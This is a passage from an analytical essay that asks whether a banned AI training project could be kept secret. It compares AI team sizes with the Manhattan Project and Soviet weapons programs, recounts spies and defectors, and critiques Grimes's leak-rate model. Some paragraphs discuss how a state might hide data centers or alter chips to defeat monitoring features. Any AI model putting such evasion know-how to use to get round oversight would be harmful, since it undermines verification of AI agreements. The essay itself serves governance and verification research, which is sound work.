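| One site against one company | 750 to 1,000 at an average Biopreparat facility | About 590 at DeepSeek | 1.3 to 1.7 |

Only the American total includes factory workers. Leaving them out lowers the GPT-4 ratio from 437 to 7 and the Gemini ratio from 100 to less than 2.

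These smaller ratios are rough. If the soldiers missing from Wellerstein's figure brought Los Alamos to 4,000 people, the ratios would double, to about 14 for GPT-4 and three for Gemini. But Los Alamos also employed machinists, clerks and guards, and AI companies seldom credit people in such jobs. Counting them would lower the ratios. Neither correction would bring the difference close to a hundredfold.

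The third row is the most useful for thinking about secrecy. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 to 4,000 people knew what the Manhattan Project was for, a range that overlaps with the size of a large AI team. So the American government, with wartime powers and remote sites, had to keep about as many informed people quiet as a big AI company employs on one model. A smaller developer would have fewer people to keep quiet, though perhaps only by a factor of three or four. DeepSeek's whole staff is close in size to the staff of an average facility in the Soviet biological weapons program.

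The Manhattan Project had an enormous number of employees who knew little about its work. They could hardly have betrayed the design of a bomb, but their presence was evidence that something big was going on, because they needed housing and food and had complaints. An AI developer has no comparable workforce of its own. It also relies on many people who know little about its work, but they are spread over many companies and countries, and most of them would be doing the same work if the developer did not exist.

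### Does the supporting workforce matter for secrecy?

A skeptic could reply that these outsiders don't affect the risk of exposure. A chip factory runs the same process, and an electrician wires the same racks, whether the chips will train a legal model or a banned one. If their work looks the same either way, they have nothing to report, and only the core team matters for secrecy.

This is right for one kind of violation, the misuse of data centers that inspectors already know about, which Baker and colleagues separate from the use of hidden ones. Suppose a company secretly uses a declared data center for a forbidden training run. The data center's builders finished their work long ago and did nothing unusual. The chip makers sold ordinary chips to a known customer. Even the technicians who replace broken parts would see busy machines, as on any other day. Hardly anyone outside the core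 team and its managers could expose the violation, except perhaps cloud staff who can see what the machines are running.

The reply fails when the data center itself is secret. The builders of Oak Ridge could not have given away the atomic bomb, because they had never heard of it. But if an agreement required states to declare their data centers, the secret would be the location of an undeclared one, which every builder would know. A builder who knew nothing about AI or the project's purpose could still tell an inspector where a building full of AI chips stands, and the inspector could check whether anyone had declared it.

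Hiding a data center can also increase the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues consider a state that builds one under water so that satellites can't see it. Few companies have experience of that, so the state might have to hire one of them, and its employees could reveal the project. Building underground, or inside something that looks like another kind of facility, avoids this problem but probably costs more and involves more accomplices than building in the open. A state might also want a factory to alter a chip's design to defeat a monitoring feature. An interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally learn of such a change, because it needs several approvals and the finished chips go through physical testing.

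Electricity use can also reveal the largest projects. Berg and Ho estimate that their hypothetical national program would draw 7.4 gigawatts if it trained its model in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants, transmission lines and fuel contracts of that size involve many people outside the AI industry. A smaller project, or one that spread its training over many sites, would need less power in any one place, but using more sites would involve more crews, landlords and neighbors.

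How much the supporting workforce adds therefore depends on whether the state already has the chips. A state that already owns declared data centers, or that stockpiled chips before an agreement came into force, can keep most outsiders ignorant, and its informed group may be little more than a few hundred researchers and managers. A state that has to buy chips and build in secret adds thousands of people who each know one incriminating fact, though few of them would recognize it as incriminating unless told what to look for.

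## Who gave the American and Soviet programs away?

Careless talk was common in the Manhattan Project, but a few spies did far more damage to its secrecy. The US Department of Energy declassified the project's official security history in 2014. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that the project's investigators handled over 1,500 leaks of classified information, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. They also took corrective action on more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material.

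Most of the leaks were accidents, and some were hardly leaks at all. In 1943, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the enormous energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, to say that God's power was greater still. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* gives the pamphlet's title as *Startling Power*. In the winter of 1945, a patent engineer read it and decided that his company should look into uranium. His boss contacted Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and that set off another investigation.

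Other cases came closer to revealing the real secret. An engineer traveling to Oak Ridge lost a highly secret file at a New York railroad station after stopping to phone his wife. A secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that the plant's product would end the war quickly, then dropped the letter on a bus. Both lost their jobs. In March 1945, a naval lieutenant at a dinner party wondered aloud when the United States would use the atomic bomb, and added that several thousand people in Tennessee were working on it. He told agents he had put this together from a 1942 Harvard lecture, articles in technical magazines and what anyone could notice while traveling for the government.

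The 100 espionage cases are only those that investigators suspected, and investigators missed every spy at Los Alamos. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that they learned of the espionage there only in late summer 1945, after the war. According to Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, officials writing the project's history in 1944 believed that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. Investigators never traced a sabotage case to enemy agents. When somebody drove nails through electric cables at Oak Ridge, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

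### How the Army kept workers and newspapers quiet

Managers enforced compartmentalization by organizing employees into small teams that were not allowed to inspect or discuss each other's work. They split up the blueprints of the plants, told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and divided orders for raw materials among several firms. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

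Compartmentalization was harder to apply to scientists. In June 1943, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on which subjects the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could discuss, and named the individuals who could discuss them. Many scientists hated such rules, and the physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month partly because of them. Leo Szilard, another physicist, claimed after the war that the rules had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. That is one critic's guess, but Groves's scientific adviser also worried that they were too strict. The rules also gave little protection against a spy like Fuchs, whose job required him to know most of what he passed on.

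The Army also hid the project from most of Congress. When the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, officials briefed a handful of House and Senate leaders, who got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on Wellerstein's work, suggests that hiding the project from American politicians may have drawn attention away from Soviet spies.

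Press censorship was voluntary. In June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. Project staff eventually checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Complete silence would have looked suspicious around Hanford, where the Army had forced about 1,200 people to move, so the censors allowed some local news that did not reveal the site's purpose. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge there, promised the newspapers that if they held back, he would tell them when the story broke. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him as saying he kept the promise on the day of the first bombing.

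The system had no penalties and usually operated after the fact. In March 1944, the Cleveland Press published a columnist's account of a "mystery city" in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article, which named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified Oppenheimer as its head and mentioned reports of huge explosions. The article also repeated a rumor about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. The military commander of Los Alamos blamed local gossip, since thousands of construction workers from the area had worked at the site and its staff shopped in Santa Fe. Groves blocked any follow-up stories. He considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that the man was in his sixties.

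Security officials could not tell most workers why secrecy mattered, so they appealed to patriotism and to loyalty toward the men at the front. These appeals probably did more to prevent leaks than the threat of prosecution, since a careless employee was usually just reprimanded and warned about the Espionage Act. But they could not work on someone whose first loyalty was to another country or cause.

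### The spies who mattered

Klaus Fuchs had the best access of the known spies. He was a theoretical physicist who wrote reports with the head of his division. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) concludes that he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb. He had joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany because he thought the social democrats had failed to stop Hitler. Later, as a refugee doing nuclear research in Britain, he offered to help Soviet intelligence. He accepted some money, but said he did so to prove his loyalty.

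Fuchs escaped detection until 1949. By then, American codebreakers in a program called Venona were reading some wartime Soviet intelligence cables, and investigators matched the cover names "Rest" and "Charles" to his movements. He confessed in early 1950, after a British interrogator let him believe that he could keep his job if he did so.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered to spy for the Soviets. In October 1944 he visited the American Communist Party's office in New York and eventually met a Soviet journalist, to whom he gave a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion, according to the Nuclear Museum. Hall told the Soviets that their country needed to keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. The Venona cables exposed Hall too, but he refused to confess, and the government did not want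 to reveal in court that it could read the cables, so prosecutors never charged him. The public learned of his spying in 1995.

Fuchs and Hall independently supplied the design of the implosion bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Having two sources was valuable because Soviet leaders such as Beria feared that the intelligence was fake. Holloway estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. That seems to be an informed guess, but it is consistent with Soviet physicists already being good enough to use what they received.

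David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos, knew much less physics than Fuchs. He spied for a ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and supplied a physical sample of part of the bomb's trigger. The FBI found him in June 1950, after Fuchs's arrest led to that of Harry Gold, a courier for both men. Greenglass then testified against Julius and his own sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and the government executed them.

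George Koval was a trained Soviet agent whom the US Army placed inside the project by accident. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and returned as an officer of Soviet military intelligence. The Army drafted him, taught him electrical engineering and sent him to Oak Ridge in August 1944 as a health physics officer, working on radiation safety. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, this gave him top-secret clearance. In 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that was developing the polonium device used to start the bomb's chain reaction, and he reported on how the polonium was made. Koval left the United States in 1948.

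Koval's role became public in 2007, when President Putin gave him a posthumous medal. Putin may have learned of him only the year before, after asking about a portrait in a museum, according to the Smithsonian Magazine article *George Koval*.

Oscar Seborer, a soldier trained in electrical engineering, worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. The FBI heard about him in 1955 from Jack Childs, its informant inside the American Communist Party. A party lawyer had told Childs in a note that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the note. Seborer had by then been abroad for four years. The public knew nothing of this until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) pieced the story together from a few dozen pages scattered through the FBI's files.

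The lawyer probably exaggerated. Los Alamos National Laboratory thinks Seborer had only a limited view of the project, and Soviet intelligence reported in a 1947 message that his group, which included two of his brothers, had hardly done any spying. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the group may have worked earlier for a different Soviet agency, so it remains unclear how much spying they did.

Belief in the Soviet cause seems to have been the main motive for these five spies. Money mattered little, perhaps because it was poor compensation for the risk of execution or decades in prison. Three had help from relatives. They held very different ranks. Fuchs was an important scientist, Hall was a very junior one, and Greenglass, Koval and Seborer were soldiers in technical jobs. Even work as a machinist or safety officer could give a spy access to secrets.

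Wartime investigators did catch some people. In 1943, they identified employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley who were passing information through local Communists to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where they could be watched. One man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory was a reserve officer, and the Army posted him to northern Canada. Security officers found highly classified papers in his baggage and had him transferred to the Pacific.

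### Why the CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb

According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the CIA expected the first Soviet test years later than it happened, mainly because it misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own, so analysts concluded that a shortage would delay the project. They also assumed that Soviet scientists would need about as long for each step as the Americans had, even though the Soviets knew that a bomb was possible and had stolen the design. The CIA still believed in 1950 that espionage had not helped the Soviet project, so undetected spying also led the United States to misjudge its rival.

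Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate as they became more precise. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but by mid-1948 they had settled on mid-1953. In June 1947, they calculated that even in the worst case the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before January 1950, but it tested one four months earlier.

Soviet security deprived the analysts of almost all direct evidence. By March 1948, CIA officers were complaining in field reports that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. But a chemical engineer in the supporting workforce had already supplied an excellent clue in December 1946, by reporting that a plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany had begun making very pure metallic calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. The plant was soon sending 30 tons a month, about a hundred times the American rate of production. Calcium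 that pure is useful for making uranium metal, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it.

A source at the plant later provided papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German scientists were producing uranium. The CIA tested samples and confirmed that the calcium was suitable. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts noticed that this would supply two large reactors, but rejected the idea because they estimated that Soviet ore reserves were too small. They trusted old geological surveys over a well-placed informant whose report matched the physical evidence. Henry Lowenhaupt, then a CIA scientist, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have been uncomfortable with secret sources. They may also have been busy with other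 work, since none of the CIA's roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

German scientists were the other human source. Lowenhaupt recalls in *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* that four days after Hiroshima, London reported that the physicist Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow. In 1946, another German physicist, Adolf Krebs, went to the Soviet Union for a job interview, learned a lot about the uranium work and was allowed to go home. He promptly crossed into West Berlin and told Western intelligence. The Soviets tightened security after four more job candidates turned up in the West. The scientists already in the Soviet Union could still write to their families, and Western intelligence used intercepted letters to work out where some of the scientists lived.

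Most of the scientists came home only after a long quarantine. Shamberg dates their return to 1953, but a CIA report based on their own testimony says the first group arrived in March 1955, after a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years. The Soviet authorities had taken them off classified work so that their knowledge would go stale. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes a joint British and American operation, code-named DRAGON, to track down the scientists, question them and persuade the best informed to defect.

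The CIA concluded from the returning German scientists' accounts that they had greatly sped up parts of the project other than weapon design, especially uranium metal production and isotope separation. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, similarly concludes from Soviet sources that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without the Germans, but not as quickly. Some of the German scientists had worked with highly radioactive waste from the plutonium plant, which arrived in containers that sometimes leaked, and they had seen no sign of safety precautions.

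American intelligence learned a lot from all this about the scale and methods of the Soviet project, but only almost six years after the first test. Not everyone was ready to talk. Heinz Barwich, who had won a Stalin Prize for his work on uranium enrichment, had dinner with American experts in 1957. When they tried to draw him out, the conversation became so tense that they had to change the subject. He defected in 1964.

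### From an anthrax outbreak to two defectors

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that a military laboratory in the city had released the bacteria by accident, and they said so publicly in 1980. But they could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the bacteria, but outside researchers could not examine them until the early 1990s. Researchers were also able to map where the victims had been then, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

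The outbreak drew attention to one military site but revealed nothing about Biopreparat's role. That information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who contacted British officials during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He explained Biopreparat's real purpose and said that its scientists were making diseases such as plague harder to treat, work that he said appalled him. His account gave British and American leaders specific places and activities to ask about, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites, where their Soviet hosts continued to deny everything.

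One of those hosts was Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's first deputy director. He toured American sites in return at the end of 1991, and later said he had found no sign of the American program that Soviet officials used to justify their own. He left for the United States in 1992. Alibek could describe the whole system, including the plants that would have produced weapons in a war, while Pasechnik had known only his own institute and parts of the wider organization. Specialists have disputed some of Alibek's more dramatic claims, but his general account of the program's size and purpose agrees with Pasechnik's. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

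Counting from 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the program ran for seven years before the outbreak raised serious suspicions, and for 17 before an insider confirmed them. Few of its staff could travel abroad. Pasechnik knew about the program because of his senior rank, which also allowed him to make the trip to Paris that gave him a chance to leave.

Two chemists made the Soviet nerve agent program public in September 1992, about twenty years after it began. Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov wrote in the newspaper Moscow News that Russia had secretly developed a powerful new type of nerve agent, now known as Novichok. Mirzayanov worked at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, where he headed a department that checked for escaping chemical traces that foreign intelligence could detect. He objected that the government was continuing the program while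 negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him that October, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1994.

### Did a few insiders do most of the damage?

The table shows the number of years from the start of each program, or from 1972 for the biological one, until the named audience found out. For the Soviet atomic project, the count runs from August 1945 until the United States learned that a bomb existed, because Western intelligence had known since 1945 that some kind of project was under way.

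| Program | Workforce | Years hidden | Who or what exposed it | Rank | Channel | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at the peak | Under 1 | Berkeley staff, then Fuchs, Hall and others | Scientists and soldiers in technical jobs | Espionage | Soviet intelligence |
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at the peak | 3 | Truman | President | Official announcement | Public |
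| Soviet atomic project | Over 600,000 in 1951 | 4 | Fallout from the first test | None | Physical trace | US government, then the public |
| Soviet biological program | 30,000 to 65,000 | 7 | Sverdlovsk outbreak | None | Physical trace and local reports | Western governments, as a suspicion |
| Soviet biological program | 30,000 to 65,000 | 17 | Pasechnik | Institute director | Defection | British and US governments |
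| Soviet biological program | 30,000 to 65,000 | 20 | Alibek | First deputy director | Defection | US government |
| Soviet nerve agent program | No reliable figure | About 20 | Mirzayanov | Department head | Whistleblowing | Public |

These cases mostly support the idea that a few well-placed insiders, rather than the mass of workers, exposed the programs. The three named Soviet insiders all held leadership positions. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts Soviet spies at less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees. Los Alamos and its associated sites had under 2% of the peak workforce but four of the five spies described above. That comparison is a little circular, since these five are famous because of what they had access to. Still, the spies investigators caught during the war were also at research laboratories, in Berkeley and Chicago.

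Greenglass and Koval were well placed but not senior. The pattern is much stronger for leaks about a program's purpose and design than for leaks about its existence. Construction workers and shoppers in Santa Fe gave away the location of Los Alamos, and a columnist on vacation could learn what they knew.

Ordinary workers may also be missing from the history because their names were never made public. When the CIA declassified its reports from the 1950s, it removed everything about most of the sources. One of them was at a soda plant in Kazakhstan when a nuclear test shook the building, and he described the fireball. Another had been at the secret plutonium site of Krasnoyarsk-26 and described its watchtowers, its underground workshops and the heat rising from the elevator shaft. Neither seems to have been a senior scientist. Historians remember Pasechnik and Alibek partly because they published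 memoirs, gave interviews or received obituaries.

The list of known spies is probably incomplete. Until 1995, the public knew of only two at Los Alamos. An older web page, *Spies*, names three and suggests that someone called "Perseus" may have been a fourth. Klehr and Haynes show that Soviet and Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall while he was alive. The real fourth spy, Seborer, became publicly known 74 years after the war. At least one source who supplied data on plutonium remains unidentified.

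A more serious problem is that the table includes only programs that were eventually exposed. It can show how secrets got out, but not how often they do or whether small programs are easier to keep secret than large ones. If a government had hidden a 200-person project for thirty years, that project would be missing from the table, and secrecy would look harder than it is.

Counting only the people who talked also understates the risks of a large program. Factories need supplies and leave waste, so the calcium from Bitterfeld and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk would have been evidence even if every employee had kept silent. But physical traces often had an innocent explanation, or one that officials preferred to believe. Analysts dismissed the calcium, and the story that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak lasted for more than a decade. The fallout in 1949 was an exception, because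 its radioactive contents could only have come from a nuclear explosion.

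## Does a smaller group keep a secret better?

History alone can't settle whether a smaller group keeps a secret better, but a simple probability model can show what the answer depends on. Suppose N people know a secret and each has the same leak rate, p, regardless of what the others do.

One person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. Because the people act independently, their probabilities multiply. All N stay quiet for one year with probability (1 − p)^N, and for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). The chance that somebody exposes the secret within t years is therefore

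1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

The number of people and the number of years enter the formula only as a product, so keeping 200 people quiet for ten years is exactly as hard as keeping 2,000 quiet for one. While the risk is small, it is close to p × N × t, so halving the group roughly halves it. A smaller group always does better in this model if p stays the same, but whether it does depends on how people behave, which the model doesn't cover.

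### Estimating the rate from three scandals

The best-known estimates of p come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), an attempt to debunk conspiracy theories. It estimates how long NASA, for example, could have hidden a faked moon landing, using leak rates from three real American scandals. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) program that collected internet users' data on a huge scale. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unscientific forensic work at the FBI.

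Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time each secret came out, and calculated p from that. For PRISM, 30,000 people over six years makes 180,000 person-years. The simple model reaches 50% when p × N × t is about 0.69, so p is about 3.9 in a million. Grimes's own figure is slightly higher because his formula differs slightly.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated rate per person per year |
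|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in ten thousand |

The highest leak rate is 60 times the lowest. Grimes's three cases don't support his suggestion that secrets last mainly because few people know them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet. PRISM and the FBI scandal both stayed hidden for six years, although he counted 60 times as many people for PRISM. The middle-sized group kept its secret longest. Grimes assumes in his model that smaller groups keep secrets better, and these data don't test that assumption.

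### What the rates imply for AI teams

The table applies Grimes's lowest and highest rates to the groups in this comparison. The 2,000 figure for people who knew the Manhattan Project's purpose is a guess near the middle of the 1,000 to 4,000 range given earlier.

| Group | People | Chance of exposure in one year, low rate | Chance of exposure in one year, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 contributors | 287 | 0.12% | 6.8% |
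| Gemini contributors | 1,254 | 0.5% | 26% |
| Manhattan Project, informed group | 2,000 | 0.8% | 39% |
| Manhattan Project, peak workforce | 125,310 | 40% | Almost 100% |

At the low rate, the full Manhattan Project workforce is more than 300 times as likely to expose its secret in a year as the GPT-4 team. If we count only the people who knew what the project was for, it is about seven times as likely, and its risk is within a factor of two of the Gemini team's. Most of the apparent advantage of a small AI team therefore comes from counting builders and plant operators who didn't know the secret.

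The chance of exposure now depends more on which rate is used than on which group is counted. Over ten years, a team of 1,254 has a 5% chance of exposure at the low rate and a 95% chance at the high one. Grimes concludes that secrets shared by 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but a group of 1,000 would take about 170 years to reach even odds of exposure at the low rate, compared with less than three years at the high rate.

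Small groups look safe from exposure at the low rate. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that 100 people would need about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes chose the low rate to favor conspirators, and an inspector who plans to rely on leaks should assume it too. At that rate, 287 people could run a banned project for ten years with a nearly 99% chance that none of them would expose it.

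### Mistakes in the formula

Grimes used a Poisson process, the standard model for rare, independent events. The chance of at least one event within t years is 1 − e^(−φt), where φ is the expected number of events per year. For N people, that number is N × p, which has no upper limit. Grimes instead set φ to the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can't exceed 1. In his formula, the first-year chance of exposure therefore can't rise above 1 − 1/e, or 63%, however many people know.

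The Dutch skeptics' site Kloptdatwel pointed this out in a note added to *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016). The mistake hardly affects the results for small groups but matters a lot for big ones. For 287 people at the high rate, Grimes's formula gives 6.6% instead of 6.8%. Grimes calculated that a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would take 3.68 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, while the simple model gives about 1.8 years.

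Another mistake, which attracted more attention, concerned groups that shrink as members die. Grimes's graph showed their cumulative chance of exposure rising for a while and then falling. That chance can only rise or level off, because a secret that gets out stays out. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the fall to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had put the group's final size into a formula that assumes a constant size.

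In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes fixed this by adding up the risk over time, but he left the cap in place. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) keeps the cap too, but allows the group to grow and measures time in weeks. The cap is now one expected leak a week instead of one a year, so the answer depends on the unit of time. For 886,640 drug company employees, the risk reaches 95% after 45 weeks in the weekly version. In the yearly version, it would take about 3.1 years with the same people and practically the same leak rate.

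Adding up the risk over time is still the right way to handle a changing group. It is useful for AI teams because former members still know what they learned. If a team of 287 replaces 43 people a year, a hypothetical turnover of 15%, then 502 people know the secret after five years. Together they have had to keep it for about 1,970 person-years, compared with 1,435 if nobody had left. At the high rate, turnover raises the five-year chance of exposure from 30% to 38%.

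### Why the rates are shaky

Even a correct formula would need a believable p. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that the headcounts are guesswork. The PRISM figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, but Robbins thinks that hundreds of people, or even tens, may have been involved. Grimes acknowledges that 30,000 is probably far too many and says he chose it to keep p low.

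The low rate is per employee, not per person who knew the secret. If only 1,000 people knew about PRISM, the same six years would imply a rate of about 1.2 in ten thousand a year for each of them. A 287-person team in which everyone knows the secret would then have a 3.3% chance of exposure in a year, 28 times the 0.12% in the table. The table's figure is therefore probably much too low, unless AI researchers are far more discreet than the people who knew about PRISM.

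The estimate from the FBI case depends even more on who is counted. Only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the center of the scandal, though Whitehurst's complaints covered the whole forensics department. Using 28 people instead of 500 raises the rate to about 0.4% per person per year, which gives a 287-person team a 69% chance of exposure in its first year. That is surely too high as a general estimate, since Whitehurst was not one of the 28.

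Grimes defends counting whole organizations by arguing, in the 2021 version, that compartmentalization can't protect a scientific fraud, because other scientists check the data and would have to join in the deception. That argument may hold for vaccines, but it doesn't apply to a covert AI project, which would have no reason to publish anything for outsiders to check.

Three cases are also very few. Even with perfect headcounts, a single exposure is weak evidence about the underlying rate of exposure. If a secret comes out after six years, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is nearly 150 times the lower end.

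All three cases are secrets that came out, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many others have never come out. Ross adds that a larger sample of exposed secrets wouldn't help, because the people keeping the hidden ones may face harsher threats or have been chosen more carefully. Grimes concedes that relying on exposed secrets might inflate his estimates of p, but thinks his generous headcounts, which lower p, more than make up for it. They might, but there is no way to check, because the size of each bias is unknown.

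Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee case. Grimes counted from 1947, the year he judged the study to have become unethical because penicillin was withheld. But the doctors had deceived their patients since 1932, so the deception lasted 40 years rather than 25. This lowers the Tuskegee rate to about 2.6 in a million, well below the figure Grimes treats as the best case for conspirators.

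Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee case alone refutes Grimes, because it shows that a secret shared by thousands can last four decades. But one such secret proves only that this is possible, which Grimes never denied. Tuskegee is an odd example of secrecy, as Hagen himself notes, because the researchers hid the truth from the patients but published their results in medical journals, where any doctor could read them.

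### A leak is not always an exposure

Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to end a conspiracy. Hagen's best counterexample is PRISM itself. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information before Snowden. These disclosures changed hardly anything, but Snowden succeeded because he brought documents.

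The Manhattan Project recorded about 1,500 leaks. Even if it had employed 125,310 people for three full years, that would be about four leaks per thousand people a year, nearly a thousand times Grimes's low rate. Yet most Americans learned nothing about the project until Truman's announcement. Grimes's p can be treated as the product of two probabilities, the chance that a person leaks and the chance that the leak reaches somebody who believes it and acts. The number of insiders affects how many leaks there are, but an attentive inspectorate could raise the second probability even if no more people talked.

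The leak rate also depends on who receives the secrets. If the five known atomic spies described earlier all belonged to an informed group of 2,000 over three years, then each year about eight in every 10,000 informed people began passing secrets to the Soviet Union. That is more than three times Grimes's highest rate, and it is probably an underestimate, since investigators may not have found every spy.

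### People do not leak independently

The model also assumes that each person decides alone whether to keep the secret. Ross questions this because someone who has kept a secret for years is likely to go on keeping it, and because senior members of a hierarchy can threaten junior ones into silence.

A group's size is a weaker guide to its chance of a leak when its members tend to act alike. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1 in 500 chance of talking in a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 86%. If either everyone talks or nobody does, the chance is 0.2%. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and it is hard to say where.

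Shared beliefs can also lead people to reveal a secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, relies on whistleblowers partly because people doing secret AI work may be afraid of what they are building. An alarming test result could make everyone on a team more likely to leak in the same week, even after years in which nobody had seriously considered it.

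The longer a group has kept a secret, the less likely it is to include someone who would expose it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a team includes someone with a 20% chance of exposing the secret each year, and that nobody else would ever talk. The chance of exposure in the first year is 10%. After ten quiet years, the team probably has no such person, and the chance for the next year is only about 2%. The simple model instead predicts the same risk every year. If real groups work this way, inspectors should expect most insider reports early in a covert project, and a project that survives its first few years may be much less likely to be exposed than the simple model implies.

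### How much likelier to talk would AI staff have to be?

The model also works when some people are more discreet than others. If each person has their own leak rate, the chance that nobody talks is still the product of the individual chances of silence. As long as the individual rates are small, the chance of exposure in a year is about 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of everyone's rates. A person who could never reveal anything adds zero to S and so doesn't change the chance of exposure.

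A few people can account for most of a team's risk of a leak. If 280 members of a 287-person team have Grimes's low rate and the other seven each have a 1 in 100 chance of talking each year, the team's yearly risk is about 7%, and the seven account for 98% of it. Dismissing the 280 would barely reduce that risk. Finding the seven would help much more, but the Army identified none of the spies at Los Alamos during the war, which suggests how hard that is.

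Two groups face the same risk of a leak when their members' chances of talking add up to the same total. The table gives break-even ratios for three AI teams. Each ratio is how many times more likely to talk the team's members would have to be, on average, than the members of a given Manhattan Project group for the two groups to face the same risk.

| Manhattan Project group | GPT-4, 287 people | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about 590 | Gemini, 1,254 |
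|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 informed | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 informed | 7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 informed | 14 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 125,310 employed | 437 | 212 | 100 |

Headcount gives AI developers a modest advantage over the Manhattan Project, but a moderate difference in loyalty could wipe it out. Small AI teams would lose the advantage if their researchers were about seven times likelier to talk than the 2,000 or so wartime workers who knew the secret, and a difference that size is easy to believe. The 437-fold difference in the bottom row is hard to believe, but it is based on all the wartime workers, most of whom had no secret to tell. For a team the size of Gemini's, a difference of 60% would be enough. Grimes's estimates differ by a factor of 60 between organizations in the same country, although some of that comes from bad headcounts. Wartime patriotism probably kept the rate down at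 Los Alamos, and AI researchers' pay and job mobility may push theirs up or down.

### Does being small change how people behave?

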